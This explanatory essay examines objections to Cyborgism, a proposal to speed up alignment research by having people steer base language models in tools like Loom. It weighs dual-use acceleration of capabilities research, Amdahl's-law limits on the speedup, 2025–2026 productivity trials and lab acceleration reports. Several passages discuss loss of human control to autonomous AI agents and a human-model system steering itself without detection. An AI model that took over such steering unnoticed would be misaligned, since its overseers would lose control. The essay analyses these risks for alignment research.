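# Objections to Cyborgism: effects on capabilities research, limits to the speedup, and value for alignment

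## What Cyborgism proposed and which failures its authors foresaw

Cyborgism is a proposal for speeding up AI alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A researcher writes and thinks with a language model, a program that continues text, rather than handing a task to an AI assistant and checking the result. The researcher chooses and corrects the model's output every few sentences, so that all the goals in the process come from the person. Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus described the idea in *Cyborgism*, a long post from February 2023. Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an alignment company where several people helped develop the ideas, coined the name.

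Critics, and in part the authors, have raised four main objections. The same tools could speed up capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The speedup could shrink as models improve. The method needs a kind of model that companies may stop releasing. And it may not produce much alignment progress.

Kees and janus expected that, unless people coordinate to prevent it, humanity will lose control of the long-term future to one or more powerful autonomous agents, meaning AI systems that choose actions to pursue a goal with little human help. They mostly left aside ways to delay this, and aimed to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models before it happened, without bringing it closer. An objection can therefore weaken the proposal by showing that the method yields little useful thinking or that it hastens the loss of control.

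### The plan it opposed

The rival plan was OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They planned to train models on human feedback, then train models to help people judge work that is too difficult to judge unaided, and finally train models to do alignment research themselves. The last step depends on their belief that judging research is much easier than producing it. If they are right, human researchers can spend more and more of their time reviewing, and eventually off-load nearly all the cognitive labour. OpenAI had some early evidence that models can help people judge work. On a summarisation task, a model's critical comments raised the number of flaws people found by 50% on average.

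Kees and janus thought this plan both dangerous and wasteful. The language models of early 2023 made poor research assistants because they drifted instead of working towards a goal, lost track of long documents, had no information about their present situation beyond the prompt, and produced output that varied widely in quality. Anyone who wants an automated researcher has to fix all of these problems, and the same fixes would supply what the models lacked as autonomous agents. Kees and janus thought this was also true of milder designs, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions or a "genie" that carries out an order and waits for the next one.

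Cyborgism's complaint about waste concerns timing. It argues that an automated assistant can do only narrow tasks until the repairs are done, and that by the time it could transform the field, someone would be close to building an agent that threatens everyone. That would leave very little time to use the assistant. Cyborgism gives no measurements for this, and the argument would fail if assistants became very useful long before they became dangerous. But OpenAI conceded a similar limit in its own plan, where it said that any model good enough to help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use unless someone has already aligned it properly.

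### Base models, tuned models and simulators

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. To generate text, a program picks a next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training, for example on human ratings of its answers, turns a base model into a tuned model, such as ChatGPT, that follows instructions. janus worked almost entirely with base models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

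The two behave quite differently. A base model that receives a short question may repeat it, add more questions or change the subject, because documents containing a question can continue in any of these ways. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a May 2023 introduction that Kees co-wrote, recommends showing a base model the kind of text the user wants, such as a dialogue already under way.

Kees and janus called base models simulators. A simulator continues whatever text it receives and has no goal of its own. It will continue a speech for some policy or a rebuttal of that speech, depending on which opening it is given. A character in the text may have plans, but they belong to the character and do not persist when the scene changes.

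This is why Cyborgism could treat the four defects as strengths, provided a person supplies what the model lacks. Text that drifts is also easy to redirect, whereas an agent resists redirection. A model with no long memory approaches a problem fresh each time, which a researcher stuck on one approach cannot do. A model without a fixed place in the world will reason from an impossible premise or write as many different people.

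High variance is useful to a researcher looking for ideas, who can keep the best outputs and discard the rest, although a company with a mass-market product has to care about its worst outputs. Suppose one continuation in twenty is excellent and the others are useless. A chatbot that gives a single answer then fails 95% of the time, but a person who generates twenty continuations has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one excellent one.

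Choosing among continuations helps only if they really differ and the person recognises the good one when it appears. Tuned models often give nearly the same answer to repeated attempts at the same prompt, even with the randomness setting turned up, a problem researchers call mode collapse. OpenAI lent this some support when it reported that some customers found InstructGPT, its tuned version of GPT-3, significantly less creative than the untuned models, although customers preferred InstructGPT on average. Variance also suits some kinds of writing better than others. In fiction an odd turn can pass for the author's choice, but in a scientific paper one false claim makes the model more likely to continue with bad text. *The Compleat Cybornaut* says that variance probably hurts technical alignment research in the narrow sense, but that there is more room for it in surrounding work such as reviewing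 literature or looking for a research method.

Kees and janus also saw a simulator's lack of goals as a safety advantage. When an agent helps with research, its preferences can influence the reasoning at many points. Each influence is small, but they all push in the same direction, and people cannot easily inspect them because they come from inside a neural network. In their view, a simulator has no such preferences.

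### A session in Loom

Loom, the authors' standard example of a tool for this way of working, shows a model's alternative continuations as a branching tree. janus built it out of frustration with AI Dungeon, a text game that in 2020 offered the only public access to GPT-3. The first continuation was usually much worse than the best the model could produce, each retry took about 15 seconds, and the game had no way to keep two promising versions side by side. *Multiversal views on language models* (2021) describes how people using GPT-3 as an ordinary writing assistant likewise came to need a tree to organise all the material it gave them.

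For example, janus generated a comments section for a draft. (The details of the comments here are invented.) The user pastes the draft into Loom as if it were already posted on a forum, then types a heading for the comments and perhaps a commenter's name. The model writes comments without being instructed to, because comments tend to come next in such a document.

The user then asks for several continuations at once. Loom sends the text to the model and adds the results below it as parallel branches. janus requested fewer than five on average, but sometimes as many as a hundred, depending on how good a result was needed. *The Compleat Cybornaut* suggests five to ten near the start of a tree, where variety is most useful, and fewer than three a few levels down.

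A model might return four comments on a draft. One is praise, one is off topic, one is based on a misreading of the draft, and one starts with a real objection but ends in platitudes. The user chooses the objection, deletes the platitudes and types the first half of a new sentence for the model to finish. janus's own written additions were mostly this short, half a sentence or even a single word. The tool's public code, socketteer's *loom*, includes a command that saves an edited passage as a new branch next to the old one, so the user can experiment without losing the earlier version.

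The user then generates again from the edited spot, usually no more than a paragraph after the last choice, and repeats this down the tree. The model's input now contains the chosen objection and the edit, so each choice affects all the text below it, even if the user types nothing. If a branch becomes unproductive, the user returns to an earlier point and tries a neighbouring branch. janus called this procedure "manual iterative rejection sampling". The largest of janus's trees had about 10,000 pages and its longest single path had about 300, so about 97% of the text was off that path.

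### Who is steering

The central claim of *Cyborgism* is that the human controls such a system because "the human is the only one steering". Kees and janus meant that human preferences alone coordinate the thinking, however much of it the model does, not that the human is the most powerful part. They contrasted this with an AI used as a genie, where the user gives an order and leaves all further choices to the machine.

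The claim fits the direction of the text better than its content. Choosing one of eight equally likely continuations supplies three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3). At roughly one bit per letter, a common estimate for English, a paragraph of 500 letters contains about 500 bits. The model and the random draws account for nearly all of the rest. The person's contribution becomes considerable over a hundred choices, and a few typed words add more, but the person never specifies most of what appears on the page. janus noticed this too, and reported being able to control any feature of the text, but only a limited number at once.

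One commenter on the post agreed that human steering captures something important but called the unqualified claim false, because the text also changes direction within each stretch the model generates, and because simulated characters sometimes do seem to pursue goals. Another thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control of the combined system. Kees and janus had already admitted a "significant risk" of building systems in which the human is not the source of agency. Without a formal account of agency to test against, they relied for the time being on the good judgement of the people doing the work. This gap is worrying because much of the safety case depends on the human supplying all the goals.

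A well-made interface helps a little. *Multiversal views on language models* reports that, in early tests with five users, design flaws could easily damage a writer's sense of owning the result. A sense of ownership is weaker than control, because a user could have it while the model mostly led the writing.

### The failures the authors listed

Kees and janus wanted more tools like Loom, and they wanted alignment researchers to have enough practice to predict how a base model will react. They also sketched a much more speculative future with models adapted to each user, people linked by sharing those models, and recordings of brain activity as an extra input. They warned that adapting a model to its user could turn into ordinary capabilities research.

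They named three ways in which the whole agenda could fail:

- **Too little effect on alignment.** The evidence that the method works was largely anecdotal, and merely doing existing research somewhat faster would buy only so much. The authors' hope lay in kinds of thinking that neither people nor models could manage alone, and they allowed that this might prove infeasible.
- **Direct improvement of capabilities.** Work meant to make a model more useful to alignment researchers could make it more like an agent, because most ways of making a system more useful also give it more to decide.
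- **Dual-use tools.** Capabilities researchers could pick up the same tools and methods and speed up their own work. Kees and janus called this "the weakest link" in their reasoning about the risks, and it worried them most.

This list omits the possibilities that the benefit might shrink as models improve and that researchers might lose access to base models. Kees and janus expected base models to become more useful as they grew more capable. *The Compleat Cybornaut* raised both problems three months later, acknowledging that the human could become a bottleneck and that developers might release fewer of their best models in base form.

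Kees and janus also entered a critique of their own proposal in a December 2023 contest run by AI-Plans.com, a site for collecting and criticising alignment plans. Under the rules in *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans*, entrants could argue for a plan's strengths as well as its vulnerabilities. The judges marked the critiques rather than the plans, so a high mark doesn't show whether Cyborgism is a good plan. The pair came second of eight entrants or teams, with a mean score of 6.9 against the winner's 7.5. The judges disagreed a good deal. Peter S. Park, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, gave 9.5 out of 10 for accuracy and 9 for communication, while Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French organisation EffiSciences gave 7 and 4 and complained of too many bullet points. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the critique 5 out of 10, and he gave no entry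 a higher mark.

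## Arguments that the tools would speed up capabilities research too

Two of the failures that Kees and janus listed would bring powerful autonomous agents closer. The tools could become agents, or capabilities researchers could start using the tools. Secrecy could help keep the tools from capabilities researchers, but it would not stop a team from gradually building an agent.

### How a useful tool turns into an agent

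*Cyborgism* illustrates the direct route with a missile. An engineer can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape or its aiming system, but can't predict the wind or how the missile will shake in flight, which limits its accuracy. An onboard computer that steers towards a chosen target removes that limit. It also moves a little of the goal-directed work from the engineer to the machine, and each further improvement of this kind moves a little more.

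Some improvements make a tool more useful without making it more of an agent, such as making Wikipedia more accurate. But Kees and janus found it hard to imagine a very useful AI system that took over no decisions. They also distrusted the usual reassurances, such as that the developers used no reinforcement learning (training by reward) or that the system acts only with the user's approval. They thought that if a system does what an agent would typically do, its developers have probably just built an agent in a new way.

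Kees and janus warned that automating the human's part would always be tempting, since it saves effort and lets the work scale. A session in Loom can save the continuations the model offered, the one the person picked and the words the person typed. Developers could train a second model to predict those choices and let it pick in the person's place. This example is an inference from their general warning, but it needs no new technique, because companies already train models on people's ratings of outputs.

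The proposal itself calls for this data. Kees and janus wanted to train models on records of how people used them, so that each model would fit its user better, and janus named such training among the most valuable next steps. A model that fits a user very well can predict the user's next choice, and nobody has said how accurate these predictions must become before the model is steering instead of the user. The proposed safeguards, constant vigilance and a preference for projects where the trade-off between usefulness and agency is easy to see, both depend on the judgement of people who want the project to succeed.

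### Adoption by capabilities researchers, and the barriers against it

The indirect route would matter less if the tools suited alignment research better than capabilities research. Kees and janus saw some reason to hope they would, because they thought capabilities research relied on experiments, quick feedback and trial and error, while alignment research was more verbal and philosophical. They didn't put much weight on this difference. Capabilities researchers had made a lot of progress with little understanding of how intelligence works, so they too might gain a lot from thinking better. Without evidence to the contrary, Kees and janus expected anything they built to help both fields.

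janus's own testimony contains a likely example, although janus presented it as a benefit. Long hours with GPT-3 had taught janus about chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. janus wrote about this in 2020, two years before it was widely recognised. Others who used GPT-3 heavily had noticed it as well, so the write-up may have changed little. But it is knowledge about getting better reasoning out of a model, and a capabilities researcher can use it at least as well as an alignment researcher can.

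"Cyborgism" proposes increasingly strict barriers. The mildest are to avoid public demonstrations and tools that work straight out of the box. If those seem too weak, the project could keep its code closed and restrict access, or in the worst case shut down. "Cyborgism" concedes that there is probably a "strong inverse relationship" between how well the softer barriers work and how much the methods speed up research. It doesn't explain why, but nobody copies a tool that barely helps, while a large effect shows in users' output, and alignment researchers at many organisations can't all learn a tool without a lot of other people finding out how it works.

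The comments under the post show how quickly the weakest barrier, not demonstrating the tools publicly, can fail. A reader who had found Loom fun but frustrating asked for a video of an expert using it and was given links to one and to a playlist. The reader also learned that the newer versions were proprietary or not publicly accessible, and that anyone interested could ask privately. Access was still restricted, but a public demonstration already existed. This barrier is hard to maintain because a demonstration is a reasonable thing to give a new user. Stricter secrecy works only if everyone who has the tool complies, and Kees and janus themselves expected independent actors to go ahead with some things that most of those actors thought harmful.

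### Why an equal speedup is not enough

Suppose alignment research needs 12 more years of work at its present speed, and capabilities research needs 8 more years to produce agents that could take control. These numbers and the speedups in the table are invented.

| Effect of the tools | Alignment ready after | Dangerous agents after | Alignment in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 8 years | No |
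| Both fields 2 times as fast | 6 years | 4 years | No |
| Alignment 3 times, capabilities 2.2 times | 4 years | 3.6 years | No |
| Alignment 2 times, capabilities 1.2 times | 6 years | 6.7 years | Yes |

If the tools speed up alignment research by a factor of *a* and capabilities research by a factor of *c*, alignment finishes first only when 12/*a* is less than 8/*c*, which means *a*/*c* must exceed 1.5. In the third row, alignment speeds up more than capabilities but still finishes second.

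Doubling the speed of both alignment and capabilities research produces no extra alignment work before the agents arrive. Without the tools, the field finishes 8 of its 12 years' worth of alignment work by then. With both speeds doubled, it has 4 years at twice the pace, which again comes to 8 years' worth. The world also has four fewer years for anything the tools don't speed up, such as writing laws or negotiating treaties, so on these assumptions an equal speedup does harm.

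The same numbers determine how well the barriers must work. Suppose the tool doubles the output of anyone who uses it, all alignment researchers use it, and progress is proportional to total output. If a fraction *f* of capabilities researchers adopt it, their field speeds up by a factor of 1 + *f*, so alignment finishes first only if the barriers keep *f* below one third.

In the example, each field is a fixed quantity of work, and alignment results don't speed up capabilities. Neither is quite true. Reasoning about what the two kinds of research are like may suggest that *a* is larger than *c*, but it can't supply the real values. Judging whether the ratio is large enough requires measuring both and knowing how far behind alignment already is.

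### The dispute over who steers

Cyborgism's defence against the direct route is that the person supplies all the goals. The AI safety researcher David Krueger objected that nobody can tell whether the person stays in control. Nicholas Kees Dupuis agreed that the objection was important and asked whether Krueger worried more about this method than about other systems with a human in the loop. Kees wrote that keeping the person fully in control was the whole point, so answering the objection seemed critical to success. The reply is candid, but it means that the control on which the safety claim depends is still a research goal.

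Other readers disagreed about what a loss of control would look like. One thought that the person, the machine or something in between might be in charge, and that only control by the person was likely to be safe enough. Another expected the combination to develop goals that neither part had before, rather than a struggle between the two. Such goals would be hard to detect because a developer could examine the model and question the person separately without finding them.

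The commenter who rejected as false the unqualified claim that humans do the steering was otherwise excited about the proposal. They noted that the hope of speeding up alignment relative to capabilities depends on that claim, and asked how the roles of person and model would change as models improve.

If the person supplies all the direction, the model on its own is just a text generator that drifts, and a better interface for steering it brings nobody much closer to an autonomous agent. If the model supplies some of the direction, improving the combined system can mean improving a partial agent, and the developers are then doing capabilities research without intending to. Krueger's question therefore needs a good answer before anyone can say that the project avoids the direct route.

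Even complete human control would be no protection against adoption by others. A capabilities researcher who steers perfectly will simply do better capabilities research.

### Whether models help alignment less than programming

In 2024, language models seemed to help capabilities research more than alignment research. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Abram Demski (2024) compared using them for programming with using them for Demski's usual mathematical and philosophical alignment work. Anthropic's AI model Claude sometimes wrote bad code, but Demski could keep pointing out the errors until the code worked. On alignment, Claude mostly agreed with Demski and summarised Demski's points, and its attempts at structured reasoning were usually wrong. Demski thought the tasks were comparable because both turn ordinary language into something formal.

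Demski described this as a general impression, mostly of versions before Claude 3. Demski added that models help beginners more than experts, so the gap might partly reflect Demski being a worse programmer than alignment researcher.

One reader replied that most of the alignment work they cared about was ordinary machine-learning research, like most capabilities work, so models would speed up both about equally. The reader said that communication took 60–90% of the effort in the conceptual work that interested them most. Models could in theory help with that communication, but the reader considered them nearly worthless for the thinking itself.

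The reader's reply narrows the gap Demski described, but it doesn't show that the tools would speed up alignment more than capabilities. Models favoured capabilities if Demski was right and neither field if the reader was right, and the invented example shows that favouring neither is not enough. A defence of Cyborgism would be that closely steering base models helps with exactly the thinking that chat assistants did badly. Some of Demski's complaints, such as the eagerness to please, do sound like they are about tuned models. But when a commenter suggested trying a base model on alignment papers, the answer was that a model had already failed to continue the beginning of a paper in an interesting way.

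Demski's own remedy was to pair alignment researchers with engineers, who would train models on the researchers' detailed feedback. Another reader objected that people planning data centres would also like an AI that can collaborate on complex topics. Demski answered that the training would target alignment work, but conceded that better feedback tools could advance any field. Demski also shared a reader's worry that helping everyone equally would do more harm than good, since people put more effort into capabilities than into alignment.

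### The externality now that laboratories use AI heavily

Since then, AI companies have begun to publish evidence about their own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, translated this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. (If the contributing factors multiply, 2 to the power 0.8 gives the same figure.)

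The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is weak evidence about conceptual alignment work. The results on those tasks fit Demski's experience that models helped most where errors were easy to point out.

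Anthropic published its own figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude assess how much of each kind of work AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. Because the company's own model did the grading, the steep rise is more convincing than the exact share.

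Anthropic sped up its research largely by delegating work to AI, the approach that Cyborgism opposed. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. A few more people using Loom would add little to that speedup.

Even a widely adopted tool might now bring powerful agents only slightly closer. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress doubles when staff work about five times faster, and disputes an estimate from Anthropic that implies something like forty times. If progress rises as a fixed power of staff speed, a tool that made every researcher at a laboratory 10% faster would speed up its progress by about 4% on Redwood's figure and 2% on Anthropic's. Powerful agents that were a year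 away would then arrive one to two weeks sooner. This inference rests on two guesses, but it suggests that Cyborgism's own side effect on capabilities research is much smaller than the speedup already under way.

The tools' effect on capabilities research is more than negligible for two reasons. First, Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention is the bottleneck on what agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Cyborgism aimed to let one person direct more machine output with finer control, so a successful tool would ease the shortage of attention that now limits a leading laboratory. Second, laboratories take leaks of such methods seriously. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

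The other is that little time may remain. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In the invented example, making only capabilities research 1.7 times as fast shortens it from 8 years to 4.7, so alignment research would have to go more than 2.55 times as fast to finish first.

A newer argument in Cyborgism's favour is that a tool for thinking should help alignment more than capabilities, if alignment depends mainly on people's thinking. Faster staff speed up capabilities only partly, because experiments and training runs also need computing power. On Redwood's guess, staff who work five times faster would double capabilities progress, while alignment might speed up nearly fivefold. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, as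 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports, but cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models. The more alignment consists of ordinary machine-learning experiments, as Demski's critic said it did, the more computing power limits it too. METR's estimate covers only capabilities, so the argument still needs a comparable measurement for alignment.

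## How large the speedup can be, and whether it lasts as models improve

Even if capabilities researchers never used a tool, it would have to speed up alignment research a lot to matter. In the invented example, where 12 years of alignment work remain and dangerous agents are 8 years away, a 50% speedup would only finish the work as the agents arrive. One commenter on *Cyborgism* said they would be very surprised if the method sped up research by even that much.

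The commenter's reason was Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much a whole process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. A hundred cooks can mix a cake quickly, but it still needs half an hour in the oven. The commenter thought that in Cyborgism the person would be the slow part that limits the speedup.

### The ceiling

Amdahl's law is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

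Here *p* is the share of the original working time that the model speeds up, *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, and *S* is the speedup of the whole. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, so *S* can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*) however fast the model gets.

| Share the model speeds up (*p*) | Speedup if that share is 2 times as fast | If it is 10 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
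| 1/3 | 1.2 | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |

If *p* is one third, a model that speeds up its share of the work tenfold already gives most of the possible gain, and all later improvements to that speed together add less than 5%. The gain levels off as models improve unless *p* also grows.

The formula also leaves out new work the tool creates, such as writing prompts and checking output. If this work takes a share *o* of the original time, the denominator grows by *o*. With *p* at one third and an infinitely fast model, an *o* of one third cancels the gain, and a larger *o* makes the researcher slower than working without the tool.

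### Reading time in Loom

Reading takes up much of the time in Loom that a faster model can't reduce. If each continuation has 100 words and the user reads 250 words a minute, five continuations take two minutes to read and a hundred take forty, however quickly the model produces them. If the model needs half a minute to generate the five and the user spends another half minute choosing and editing, generation is one sixth of a three-minute round. A model that answered instantly would then make the session at most 1.2 times as fast. Reading technical arguments at 250 words a minute is optimistic, and slower reading would reduce the maximum speedup further.

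A better model can help more than a faster one. If one continuation in twenty is excellent, reading twenty takes eight minutes and gives a 64% chance of finding at least one. If a better model makes one in four excellent, reading five takes two minutes and gives a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵). The objection is therefore too strong if it relies on the human's time being fixed.

But this saving reduces how much the user steers the model. Picking one of five equally likely continuations supplies about 2.3 bits of direction, compared with none for accepting the only one offered. Sessions are quickest when the user reads and steers little, but Cyborgism's safety case depends on that steering.

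Loom could already colour the text by how probable the model had found each token, and Kees and janus suggested using a small model to estimate features of the possible continuations. Signals like these might let a user dismiss a branch at a glance. If the user could dismiss half the branches this way, reading five continuations would take one minute instead of two. But a filter that picks the branches itself automates part of the human's role, which is the slide towards agents that Kees and janus warned about.

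### The long tail and the estimates

The commenter supported the low estimate with alignment researcher John Wentworth's argument about the value of the long tail. Much of the value of automating a job comes only when the machine can handle nearly all the rare cases, because until then a person has to stay at hand. A car that drives itself except in unusual situations still needs a driver, who can't do much else.

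In research, *p* can therefore be much smaller than the share of steps a model can perform. Suppose a model gets 90% of the steps in a project right, but the researcher doesn't know in advance which ones, and checking a step takes a third as long as doing it. Even if checking takes no time on the steps the researcher has to do anyway, the project still takes 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4 of the original time. The speedup is 2.5, compared with 10 if no checking were needed. The commenter concluded that closely steered models would add little compared with agents that need no such attention.

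Wentworth's own estimate was higher. He thought AI tools could plausibly double the pace of alignment research, or at the optimistic end increase it five to ten times. He too expected a limit, because most of the essential thinking would still pass through the user. His figures concern the steps that hold back work on the hardest alignment problems, and he thought a similar gain in general writing or coding speed would be easier to get. By the formula, a tool must speed up more than half of the work to double the pace, and more than 90% to increase it tenfold.

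Someone who was building such tools replied that they aimed for at least a tenfold speedup or, failing that, some specific breakthroughs. Another reader guessed that mathematical software and Google Scholar had each made research 1.3 to 2 times as productive, and couldn't think of a single product that had tripled it. To test any candidate, they suggested asking whether you would rather work nine hours without the tool or three hours with it. All of these numbers are guesses, and all but the commenter's are about AI research tools in general rather than Cyborgism.

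Another reader, answering the Amdahl objection, agreed that agents would eventually outcompete people working with models. But they thought nobody could say in advance how far human-steered AI could go, and they wanted to build tools that would keep people in the loop for as long as possible. Kees and janus hoped instead for ideas that neither a person nor a model would have reached alone. Amdahl's law compares two ways of doing the same work, so it doesn't limit the value of such ideas, but nobody can use it to estimate that value either. *Cyborgism* also raises the question of "exactly how big the upside really is".

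A low ceiling on the speedup would also limit the harm. Capabilities researchers who used Loom would have to read the continuations too, and if the tool couldn't make anyone more than 1.5 times as fast, it couldn't speed up their field by more than that. But they can often run code instead of reading it closely, which raises *p*, and those who delegate to agents avoid the reading limit altogether.

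### Experiments on people working with AI

In the best-known measurement, AI slowed developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

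Screen recordings help explain the result. With AI allowed, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. A model that responded instantly would have saved them only about 4% of their time. Becker and colleagues thought the developers' knowledge of their own code and the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown, and warned against assuming that developers elsewhere would be slowed down too.

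A follow-up that began in August 2025 had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who had returned from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no change. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they kept back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. Some also worked on something else while an agent ran, which makes hours per task hard to define. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

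METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot in which everyone did the same task and nobody had to work without AI. It randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This is direct evidence that the human's share of the time can shrink as models improve, at least on a task scored by running time. Because the figure compares two models, it doesn't show how much either one helped compared with working without AI.

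None of these trials tested Cyborgism's own method, in which a person steers a base model through a tree of continuations. The participants worked on code with tuned models. The 2025 trial still gives reason for caution about Cyborgism's evidence, which is largely personal testimony, because experienced professionals misjudged their own speedup by about 39 percentage points and thought they were faster when they were slower.

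Forecasters have also been wrong in both directions. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted that AI would cut the time in the 2025 trial by nearly 40%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR later found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, METR also observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The public evidence does not yet show delegation hitting a ceiling like the one reading time imposes on Loom.

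### Experiments on AI doing research alone

If a model alone does better research than an expert, it is less clear what the expert adds by steering it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well experts and models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, which is one part of research. They wrote eight open-ended machine-learning tasks and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task. The expert or model described each experiment in words, and the same AI coding agent always carried it out, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

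The main measure was how much of that computing time a model needed to match the best expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, had doubled only about every 15 months.

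Making experiments 2.3 times as fast speeds up a whole project by less if the other work takes as long as before. For example, if experiments take half of the project's time, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of about 1.4.

Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four tasks, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. This roughly halved the efficiency of the two models they tried, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts never faced the harder version. In a sample of 540 final submissions from models, none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the test gives no reason to think that people supply the inventions. The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The best of them measured early on how much scores varied between identical runs and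 ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while the model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

The experts could not use AI to design or interpret their experiments, so the study does not compare an expert working with a model to the model alone, which is the most important comparison for evaluating cyborgism. An expert who contributed only a sense of which results to trust might help Opus 5.5 do better, or might just slow it down.

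Humans could also end up doing only the last steps of the work. For example, a model might find all the main ideas for a new algorithm, and the researchers would only verify, simplify and clarify its proof.

This would be close to the division of labour that OpenAI planned in 2022, and nearly the reverse of a session in Loom, where the person intervenes every paragraph. It suits a problem that others stated long ago and whose solution experts can check line by line. The researchers' time would still be a limit, but they would spend it only once.

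### From checkable tasks to open-ended research

Much alignment research lacks both those advantages. A researcher trying to define what it means for an AI system to have a goal can't run a test to see whether the definition is right.

In METR's latest evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR gives models tasks that people have also completed, and measures each task's difficulty by how long the people took (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. The latest evaluation adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities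 are still improving exponentially.

Results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are much more like conceptual alignment research than speeding up a script is. Models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

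Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the result. It cautioned that progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

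So the results on checkable tasks are only weak evidence about how quickly models could do alignment research alone. They are better evidence against using Cyborgism for well-defined problems, where a person who intervenes every paragraph now probably adds more time than they save. Cyborgism is now best suited to work in which models produce useful ideas but judge them badly. Involving a person there is worth the delay, but they have to read what the model writes, so this is also where Amdahl's law limits the speedup most. If models learn to judge such work as well as people do, that limit will disappear and so will most of the speed advantage of having a person steer, but the safety reason for it would remain.

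## What users reported, and whether base models stayed available

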